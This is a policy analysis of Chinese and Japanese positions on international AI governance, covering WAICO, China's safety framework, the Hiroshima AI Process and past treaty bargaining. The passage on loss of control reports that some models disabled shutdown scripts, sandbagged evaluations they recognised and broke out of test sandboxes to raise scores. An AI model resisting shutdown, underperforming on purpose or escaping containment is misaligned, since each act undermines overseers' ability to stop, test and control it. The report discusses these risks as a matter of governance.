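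China offers training, shared infrastructure and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations and groups, and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. The training pledge is modest, at about seven places per country per year if spread evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77. The open models, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised in Shanghai, are probably worth much more to the countries that receive them.

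Open-source models create a conflict within China's own position. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy once the model has spread. The committee also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. But a government has a much better chance of recalling a dangerous model if it is closed. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), issued in Shanghai in July, deals with the conflict by asking countries to build open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner", but it does not define which models would be too dangerous to release.

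Finally, China consistently demands an end to exclusive technology groups. Chinese diplomats objected to "technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements" in the position paper, and the Xiong'an participants rejected governance by "small circles" in cyberspace. Neither passage names anyone, but the description fits Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain arrangement, well.

### How seriously do the texts take loss of control?

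A promise to keep AI under human control commits a government to very little, but the technical guidance behind the promise has become more specific. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 of the safety framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

Version 3.0, which the committee released on 14 September 2026, goes further. Its preface warns that AI is already tending to accelerate itself, as models optimise and repeatedly improve themselves, and that people might become unable to predict or control the technology's speed and direction. A separate box lists behaviour that people in the industry have reported. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, and some broke out of isolated test environments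 into real outside systems to improve their scores. Much the same cases worry safety researchers in the United States and Britain.

The committee wants laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to deal with these dangers. It also calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. But in its opening principles it makes innovation and development the "first priority", while also treating risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance.

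The framework is guidance, not law, so it doesn't oblige any developer to stop training a model. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (央视新闻, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That may give it more force than a voluntary code has in countries where companies can more easily ignore the regulator's wishes.

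In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing frontier AI development worldwide, which would need China's cooperation. When a reporter asked about American calls for a slowdown, Guo neither accepted one nor explicitly ruled it out. Guo replied that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su does not speak for Beijing, but Guo's answer does not contradict that view.

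CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. If so, their warnings about loss of control are consistent with their refusal to endorse a pause, because they would see the danger as something to manage while development continues. A government with this view might accept common tests, incident reports and emergency contacts with Washington much sooner than a halt. Xiao says of China's partners that many developing countries find uses of AI in health, farming and education more immediate than debates about frontier models.

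### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's largest practical step has been to found its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). In November, Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the government was stepping up its preparations by June 2026. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

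Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It must follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance in AI and steering AI's development in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference emphasises development more, giving WAICO the task of closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. It also promises that membership will be open to all.

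These accounts of the agreement do not cover how the organisation will take decisions, which bodies will run it or who will pay for it. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, wrote in August that little was known about how it would work or be funded. If China pays for most of the work and members decide by consensus, Beijing can block anything it dislikes and other members will hesitate to offend it. Majority voting would give the other members more independence. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan has offered to host an office for Central Asia, so at least one founder expects the organisation to have a presence outside Shanghai.

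The agreement is a treaty, which China's legislature ratified on 6 November 2026, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) notice *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The provisions that Chinese officials have described mainly create an organisation and set its goals, so a state could apparently join WAICO without changing any of its AI laws. The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, imposes duties on how governments regulate AI.

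### Who joined, and who stayed away

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists the founders as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. These add up to 28, not 29, so the Asian count probably excludes China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the Asian founders, and Caixin Global names Ethiopia and Cameroon among the African ones.

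No G7 country or EU member signed, and neither did South Korea. Serbia was the founder that most surprised European observers, and Caster described its signature as a wake-up call for the EU.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, which was quick growth for a two-week-old organisation, but most of the countries WAICO is supposed to serve had not signed. Only 13 of Africa's 54 states had. Russia is not in the Group of 77, so at most 36 of the signatories are, which is fewer than three in ten of the group's members.

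The states that did not join may have been waiting to see what the organisation would offer. Signing takes time, and a government can accept Chinese training or download Chinese models without being a member. Still, China cannot yet claim to speak through WAICO for developing countries as a whole.

### Can a UN-centred order include a rival forum?

WAICO sits outside the UN system, which seems to conflict with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel. Fu says the two will do different work, with WAICO concentrating on skills, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications to "complement and reinforce" the UN's efforts. Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which suggests that he did not see the new body as a threat. Amandeep Gill, his envoy on technology, was more guarded, saying at the same briefing as Fu that initiatives should complement one another and that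 the UN should remain "the inclusive home for AI governance".

The G7 and the OECD also write AI principles outside the UN, so a critic who objects to WAICO only for being outside the UN would have to object to them too. China can add that WAICO is open to every country, unlike the G7.

However, Fu's division of labour is not clear-cut. The founding agreement lists global governance among WAICO's aims. In Framework 3.0, the standards committee wants countries to use WAICO and similar platforms to align their rules and technical standards and to agree early on a widely accepted framework for global governance. If WAICO starts to issue standards, it will do work that China says belongs mainly to the UN.

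The organisation may matter most as a place to prepare for UN meetings. Blablová expects it to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly predicted that the planned body would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN, while the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, kept control of domestic rules. If so, China would be using WAICO to gain more influence in the UN, much as G7 countries coordinate before larger meetings.

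WAICO could also make China a tougher negotiator, as Fearon's model implies for any bloc with its own forum. The effect is probably small so far because the organisation has delivered little.

### Safety, influence or chips?

Analysts disagree about Beijing's motives. Some see a sincere interest in safety, and the best evidence is the domestic guidance. Version 3.0 of the framework contains advice for developers, rules for grading risks and an appendix on managing AI agents, which is far more work than a diplomatic gesture would require. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers brought to the world's attention in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Self-interest is reason enough to prepare, since a system that escaped control could do as much damage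 in China as anywhere else.

The evidence of Chinese concern about AI safety has limits. The framework includes a full English translation, so it was also meant for foreign readers, and its advice is voluntary. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. China may be sincerely concerned about safety and still put growth first when the two conflict. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the Chinese warnings seriously enough to argue that both countries should slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

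China's desire for influence among developing countries explains WAICO better than concern about safety does. In Shanghai, Xi promised training, cooperation centres and weather warnings, and almost none of the countries developing frontier AI are members of the organisation. Caster argues that an organisation can shape what others accept as good practice by training officials and setting standards, even if it never replaces existing forums. Some Chinese scholars speak openly of a rival system. Wang Yiwei, of Renmin University, told Tao and Sun that only China's digital system is truly independent of the American one.

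China also has a commercial motive. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, thinks China wants its open models to become the world's default and to weaken the pricing power of American companies. She doubts that this will make Chinese developers rich, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may copy. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the country's models and infrastructure than through documents.

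Pakistan's UN ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, welcomed WAICO because developing countries need data, computing power and tools to build AI themselves. If China supplies these, its partners benefit whatever its motives, so its pursuit of influence is a poor objection to the offer. Blablová is more sceptical that China will supply them, and describes WAICO on present evidence as a container for projects that China was already running with individual countries.

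The remaining explanation is that Beijing wants to weaken US export controls on chips, and the texts are quite open about this. The framework lists export controls as a risk to AI safety. In its section on computing infrastructure, the committee accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software, tools and services. The chair's statement from Shanghai asks for stable supply chains and fair competition among companies from all countries. Xiao says that governance should not become a tool of technological containment, and that controls on advanced chips are one cause of new digital divides. Xiao also accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns.

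China very likely wants US export controls on chips lifted, but a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige the United States to sell them. The 2024 resolution passed by consensus partly because it did not attempt to impose such an obligation. China's language is more likely to work slowly, by persuading other countries that the controls are unfair and making them reluctant to join. A campaign against export controls also doesn't explain why a standards committee would write at length about models that resist shutdown.

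A concrete offer would reveal more than another declaration about how China weighs these motives. If Beijing mainly wanted safety, it might let outsiders test its leading models even while the chip controls stayed in place. If it mainly wanted chips, it would allow the tests only if the controls were lifted. If it mainly wanted influence, it would argue hardest about which organisation ran the tests, and would probably propose the one in Shanghai.

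## What does Japan want from international AI rules?

Japan wants countries to have compatible AI rules, so that the work a company does to comply with one government's rules also counts under others. Japanese officials call this interoperability. Countries can have different laws as long as they share enough principles, terms and reporting methods to connect them. Japan has long preferred voluntary rules for this purpose, although the government is now preparing binding domestic requirements for providers of the most powerful models.

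Tagui Ichikawa, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, explains this preference in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for CSIS, a Washington think tank that the Japanese government helped to fund. In Ichikawa's account, Japan recognises that it can neither set standards by dominating the market, as the United States can, nor lead worldwide standard-setting, as the European Union can. It therefore tries to get both to agree on core principles and leaves each to write its own rules. Japan cares more about avoiding incompatible US and EU standards than about which one prevails.

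This makes Japan a natural go-between, but under Fearon's model it is a weak bargainer because it has a lot to lose if the talks fail.

### Guidelines first, then a law without penalties

Japan's foreign policy on AI closely follows its domestic policy. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries merged their earlier guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, which match the code of conduct the G7 agreed under Japan's presidency. The guidelines have no legal force. Ichikawa thinks they can work because most Japanese companies accept such norms as part of their relationship with government. But the guidelines often fail to reach smaller companies, and malicious users ignore them.

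Guidelines are also easy to update. The ministries revised them in March 2025 and plan a new version for March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The draft covers AI agents and robots, with measures such as limiting a system to the permissions it needs and stopping it when it behaves abnormally.

Japan's AI Act of 2025 added few obligations. Its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters within the government. Under the Act, officials are also to issue guidelines in line with international norms, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and advise companies.

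The Act sets out responsibilities for companies, but Ichikawa notes that it contains no new regulations or penalties. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* points out that companies need not disclose how their systems work or explain their outputs, so they may interpret the principles in a self-serving way or ignore them. Under the Act, a developer could release a frontier model in Japan without testing it for dangerous capabilities. Existing laws would still apply, including those for fields such as medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

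Ichikawa attributes this light-touch approach partly to culture. He argues that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics that a future AI could threaten humanity's survival, partly because of religion and popular stories about machines. He adds that Japan's legal system makes precautionary regulation hard to enact, and that officials fear such rules would hold back innovation.

The cultural explanation is probably the weakest of these. The Cabinet Office's stated reasons for the Act are that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many citizens are anxious about its risks. A wish to catch up is enough to explain a law that promotes AI. The government also started drafting penalties within a year and a half of passing the Act, which would be unlikely if public optimism were the main reason for avoiding regulation.

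Comparison with other countries also influenced Japan's domestic policy. In February 2024 a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa thinks the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. On this reading, Japan regulates partly to keep up with its partners, and would probably follow them whether they move towards binding rules or relax their rules.

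### The Hiroshima principles and code

Japan's main contribution to international AI rules is the Hiroshima AI Process. G7 leaders launched it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October they issued 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a code of conduct of 11 voluntary actions.

*Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit, summarises the actions. Developers should identify risks, monitor vulnerabilities after release, report publicly on their systems and share information. They should also have policies for governance and risk management, maintain security controls, and help people recognise where content came from. The other actions concern safety research, using AI on global problems, technical standards and safeguards for data. None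 of the actions caps a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider package that added principles for everyone involved with AI, an OECD report on generative AI and a set of joint projects, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025). The paper, by two legal scholars who work in Japan, compared the code with national rules across the G7 and found a close match. This helps explain how seven governments agreed on the code within six months. It also means the code probably changed little inside the G7, because member governments already wanted companies to do much of what it recommends.

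### What companies report, and who checks it

At first, the code had no system for monitoring whether anyone followed it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to design one, and the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer questions based on the 11 actions, in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. They must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and report again each year. The OECD publishes the reports in full.

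In the first version, companies wrote their answers as free text. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) evaluated that round for the Brookings Institution in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They found that companies benefited from reporting, both internally and with outsiders, but that the flexible format made reports hard to compare and it was unclear who they were for. The reports also varied in length. Bogen and colleagues list one of 10 pages from Abeja, a medium-sized Japanese company, and one of 23 pages from Amazon.

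The OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0 on 28 May to try to fix some of this. It combines multiple-choice questions with written answers, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要* explains. It also separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only use them, and covers newer technology such as AI agents.

Participation has grown slowly. The OECD published reports from 19 organisations in April 2025, and the first round eventually produced 25. More than 50 then pledged to use version 2.0, but only 31 organisations' answers were public by 2 October 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The article compares the 31 with the original 19, but the first round's full total of 25 is a fairer baseline. Seven of the 31 were Japanese companies, the same number as in April 2025.

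These totals are a poor measure of how much frontier AI the framework covers. Those that pledged in May included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm only that a company is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

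The only sanction is removal from the list, so a developer that never reports faces none. The OECD may delist a company that stops reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with its report. But OECD staff do not assess the substance of reports, so evidence of inaccurate answers or inconsistent conduct would usually have to come from a journalist, a regulator or someone inside the company.

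### Taking the process beyond the G7

In May 2024 Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that support the "spirit" of the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, and grew to 66 by March 2026 and 70 by August, counting the EU. A parallel Partners Community for companies, nonprofits and international organisations had 52 members by October.

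This makes the Friends Group nearly twice the size of China's WAICO, but it is easier to join because its members accept no binding commitments. Some countries see no need to choose between them. Ministers from Laos and Indonesia attended the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, and both countries signed WAICO's founding agreement four months later. Brazil, another WAICO founder, sent an observer to the Tokyo meeting.

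Attendance in Tokyo suggests that many members are not very active. Only 34 of the 66 took part, and nine countries, including Japan, sent someone of ministerial rank, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

At that meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an Action Plan of voluntary activities for the following year. Members and partners plan workshops on the OECD's principles and the reporting framework, seminars on governing AI, and studies of how the Hiroshima code fits with other rules. The World Bank and Japan will run an AI Academy for members, with courses on skills, infrastructure, small AI models and tools for local languages.

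The plan has some practical value, particularly the training. But it lists only four governments as project leaders: Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore. Several entries from American companies mainly describe things the companies were already doing. Anthropic's entry, for example, lists its transparency website, its index of AI use and its existing safety policy. The item closest to frontier safety is a workshop on modeling large-scale risks to society, planned by SaferAI, a European nonprofit.

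Japanese officials describe the process in two different ways. At the Tokyo meeting, vice-minister Tomoaki Shimada offered to help partners, including those in the Global South, build AI ecosystems suited to their own circumstances, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026). This is close to China's argument that each country should choose its own path. In October, communications minister Hisayuki Fujii told G7 ministers that Japan would use the Friends Group to share the G7's values globally, as 春夏冬 reported.

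The two messages are compatible as long as the values stay general, since few governments object to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The messages would be harder to reconcile if Japan asked members to accept specific duties that the G7 had written without them. China could then argue, as it already does about small exclusive groups, that Japan is inviting developing countries to follow rules they had no say in.

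### Can reputation replace enforcement?

The most common criticism of the Hiroshima process is that companies can ignore it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who want to strengthen the code, acknowledge that such soft law does not guarantee compliance. CAIDP belongs to the Partners Community, yet it told G7 leaders in 2025 that voluntary commitments would not protect human rights. It urged them to ratify the Council of Europe's convention and to require developers to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

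Supporters reply that publishing a report puts a company's reputation at stake, because customers, investors and journalists can compare what it promised with what it did. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, from the OECD, includes proposals to add to this pressure by creating a logo for participants and engaging large investors that value transparency. The OECD now lists participants under a Hiroshima process brand.

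Reports can put reputational pressure on companies only if outsiders can tell a good report from a bad one. The first reports were hard to compare, and nobody had checked them. Several participants told the OECD that people should praise, not penalise, a company for publishing even a modest report. That may be sensible when the aim is to attract newcomers, but praising every report gives companies little reason to improve theirs. Multiple-choice answers should make reports easier to compare, though an independent check on even a few each year would probably help more.

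Reputation also has the least effect on the companies that matter most in an emergency. A developer that sells to nobody in the G7, or that thinks it is about to gain a decisive lead, has much less to lose from a false report than a well-known cloud provider with government customers.

The other defence is diplomatic. Relations between the United States and the EU over AI regulation worsened in 2025, when Vice President JD Vance strongly criticised European rules at the Paris summit. Ichikawa saw an opportunity for Japan to coordinate between them, since it was on fairly good terms with both. The Americans and Europeans had also already agreed to the Hiroshima process, so neither had to accept the other's law.

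Events in 2026 partly support this defence. In May the G7's digital ministers praised the revised reporting framework and welcomed more developing countries into the Friends Group, according to a Japanese translation of their declaration from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The process was absent from the leaders' texts at Évian but returned in October, when France held an online meeting of the same ministers on the security of frontier AI. The United States and the EU both took part.

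The French chair's statement from that meeting covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release. The statement lists the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing work that governments could draw on. 春夏冬 sees this as a gain for Japan, which already helps to run the framework and can bring it into any new arrangement without having to fight over the design of another.

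The statement also raises the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate discussions on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but ministers did not decide to create one. The chair issued the text, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a joint declaration would be.

The process has kept the United States and Europe in one framework by requiring very little of either. It may help a future treaty because it has given companies and officials in many countries a common set of questions about risk, and a treaty could later make answering them compulsory. The framework might not survive that change, since some participants joined because it was voluntary.

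### Taira's case for including China

A process that began in the G7 gives China no part in writing the rules. Masaaki Taira, a member of Japan's lower house and a former minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity, argued in a speech near Tokyo on 12 June 2026 that global AI governance cannot work if China is excluded in this way. The Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026) summarises the speech.

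Taira said Japan has tried to become the world's most AI-friendly country and has avoided European-style regulation. He credited this approach with attracting six to seven trillion yen of investment in data centres. Because Japan is weak in frontier language models, it is concentrating on robotics and industry-specific AI.

He then named four risks that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve on their own and, most seriously, humans losing control. He argued that if only Western countries tightened their rules while others carried on without limits, innovation and risk would fall out of balance. He proposed international governance that includes China and is modelled on how the world learned to manage nuclear weapons.

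The argument is strongest for burdensome restrictions. A cap on training would give Chinese developers an advantage if only Western companies observed it, and a dangerous Chinese model could harm Japan as easily as an American one could. The argument is weaker for measures that burden developers little. An American company that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons reduces one source of danger even if no Chinese company does the same, and it is unlikely to lose the lead by testing.

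Making China's participation a condition also lets Beijing delay everyone else's rules by staying out. Taira did not argue that Japan should wait, and he presented the Hiroshima process as part of Japan's contribution, but that process was never designed to negotiate with China. The comparison with nuclear weapons could mean international inspections, a ban on the spread of a technology, or arms control between the two strongest powers, and Japan would take part in negotiating only some of these.

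Taira was speaking as a former minister, so his speech is not government policy. It shows that a Japanese politician with experience of the subject can support both tighter global rules and a friendly climate for AI companies. Since Japan has few frontier developers of its own, a worldwide limit would do it less direct harm than it would do the United States or China. Japan would still be harmed if the limit slowed development of the American models its industries use or investment in its data centres.

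### Binding duties at home, no stated position on a global limit

The Japanese government moved away from purely voluntary rules in November 2026. On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require providers of AI above a certain performance level to take safety measures, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A week later the group saw a fuller outline, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). By the end of the month the government had settled the main points of the amendment, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

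| | AI Act of 2025 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No binding duty | Duty for providers of high-performance AI |
| Reports to the government | No binding duty | Duty, including for serious accidents |
| Government's powers | Investigate, guide and advise | Also recommend changes and issue orders |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |

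The proposals target models that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They also address the danger of AI escaping control. A company that took poor precautions would face a penalty only if it disobeyed an order or failed to report.

The duties would also cover foreign companies, which may be their most important feature because Japanese companies build few frontier models. Kyodo had earlier reported, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), that officials still had to work out how to protect Japanese users if American developers came under the rules. A developer that disliked an order could presumably withdraw its model from Japan, which limits what the government can demand on its own. An international agreement would reduce that problem because a company that left one market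 would still face the same duty in others.

These rules govern conduct and would not limit how capable a model may become. Japan's government appears to have stated no position on a binding international limit on capability. Communist members of parliament have asked the government to press other countries to suspend or ban the development of the most advanced AI, as 春夏冬 mentions, but Fujii's contributions to the G7 meeting in October concerned risk assessment, information sharing and cooperation with other countries.

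The November proposals still give some indication of which international agreements could win approval in Japan. If parliament passes them, a treaty requiring developers to take safety measures and report serious accidents would add little to Japanese law. A cap on training would go much further, and ministers would have to make the case for it from scratch.

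## How did China and Japan bargain over earlier treaties?

China and Japan have been bargaining over arms and environmental treaties since the 1960s. The four on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and landmines are useful precedents for AI. Japan joined all four, though it took more than six years to ratify the nuclear treaty after signing it and refused a new round of climate targets in 2010. China joined the nuclear and ozone treaties years late, joined the climate treaties without accepting binding cuts, and has stayed out of the landmine treaty.

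Japan complained most persistently that its competitors would face lighter obligations. China objected that others had written the rules, or that it could not afford to follow them. Both governments changed their positions when others addressed their complaints or when staying out put them at a serious disadvantage.

### Nuclear weapons: why Japan signed and then waited

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together during the Cold War. The treaty allows the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, including China, to keep their weapons. All other parties promise not to acquire any and must accept international inspections, known as safeguards, of their civilian nuclear plants.

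Japan belonged to the Western camp, but the Soviet Union blocked it from joining the Geneva committee that discussed the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime*. Japanese diplomats therefore lobbied both superpowers from outside. In December 1966 they wanted China and France to join the treaty, a duty on the nuclear powers to disarm, and protection for states without nuclear weapons. They considered two other demands indispensable: that the United States remain free to bring nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, and that Japan remain free to consult nuclear powers about such weapons.

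In 1969 Japanese officials drew up a list of their requests that had made it into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the disarmament clause and a review conference every five years. Takeda notes that Mexico, West Germany and others had pushed for many of the same provisions. The officials needed the ruling party's permission to sign, so they had a reason to exaggerate Japan's influence.

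Japan signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 3 February 1970 and said it would watch three issues before ratifying. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal paper, lists them as nuclear disarmament, the security of states without nuclear weapons, and equal treatment in civilian nuclear energy. Equal treatment mattered most to Japanese industry. Western Europe had its own inspectorate, Euratom, and Japanese companies feared that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect them more strictly than their European competitors and expose their industrial secrets.

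In public, the Japanese government blamed its delay in ratifying the NPT on the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (The Japan Times, 2008) describes declassified papers indicating that the government actually wanted to avoid upsetting members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party who favoured a Japanese bomb. When American officials proposed a joint statement in 1973 that would have committed the prime minister to ratification, Japanese officials cited opposition within the party, and the clause was dropped. This was an example of Putnam's two-level game, in which negotiators can resist foreign demands because few agreements would win approval at home (a small "win-set").

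By the mid-1970s Japan had obtained much of what it wanted. In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan with the same method and workload as the Euratom countries. Staying out of the treaty was also becoming riskier, because Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, whose contracts since 1971 had allowed Washington to cut off supplies that conflicted with US obligations under the treaty.

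India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a study of the aftermath, argues that the test spurred on supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the United States and Canada, and that the tougher policies that followed help explain why Japan, Italy and South Korea soon ratified it. The timing is consistent with this argument, although the main breakthrough in Japan's talks on inspections came before the test.

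Prime Minister Takeo Miki still had to win over his own party. Foreign ministry officials repeatedly visited members of Seirankai, a conservative faction, and Miki agreed to seek a joint statement with Washington on Japan's security. The ministry also pointed out in its paper that Japan could leave the treaty on three months' notice in an extreme emergency. Parliament approved the treaty in May 1976, and Japan ratified it on 8 June.

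### Nuclear weapons: how China changed its mind

CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* acknowledges that Chinese leaders in the 1970s called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a conspiracy by the two superpowers to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. The People's Republic had no part in drafting it because it did not hold China's seat at the UN until 1971. Yet China benefited from the treaty while denouncing it. Senior Chinese officials worried in the early 1970s that Japan would build a bomb, and Japan's ratification made that less likely without requiring any concession from China.

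China's objections to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) weakened during the 1980s. The number of parties rose from 97 at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019). Many of the new members were developing countries, which made it harder for China to reject the treaty on their behalf. The superpowers had also begun to reduce their arsenals. China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and the United States made membership a condition of carrying out a 1985 agreement on nuclear trade.

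Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required little change from China, because the treaty recognised it as a nuclear power and it had already made many of the required promises. The timing had more to do with diplomacy, as China was trying to end the isolation that followed its violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) reported that France agreed to sign in June 1991, which left China as the only major nuclear power outside the treaty.

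Two months later Toshiki Kaifu, Japan's prime minister, became the first G7 leader to visit China since the crackdown. Kaifu wanted China to do more against nuclear proliferation, and China announced during the visit that it would join the treaty. Japan was then providing about 70% of China's development aid, and the two governments discussed roughly $6 billion more. The aid probably affected the timing of China's announcement more than its decision to join, because Chinese officials had been debating membership since about 1987.

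China acceded to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992, and by that August the treaty had more than 150 parties, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). Governments extended it indefinitely in 1995. But the treaty contains no penalties, and membership did not settle what China could sell abroad. In late 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The United States held up export loans and considered wider sanctions until China pledged, in May 1996, not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to IAEA inspectors.

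### Ozone: a ban on trade and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrialised countries made and used most of these chemicals. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply but no guaranteed money, and China and India stayed out.

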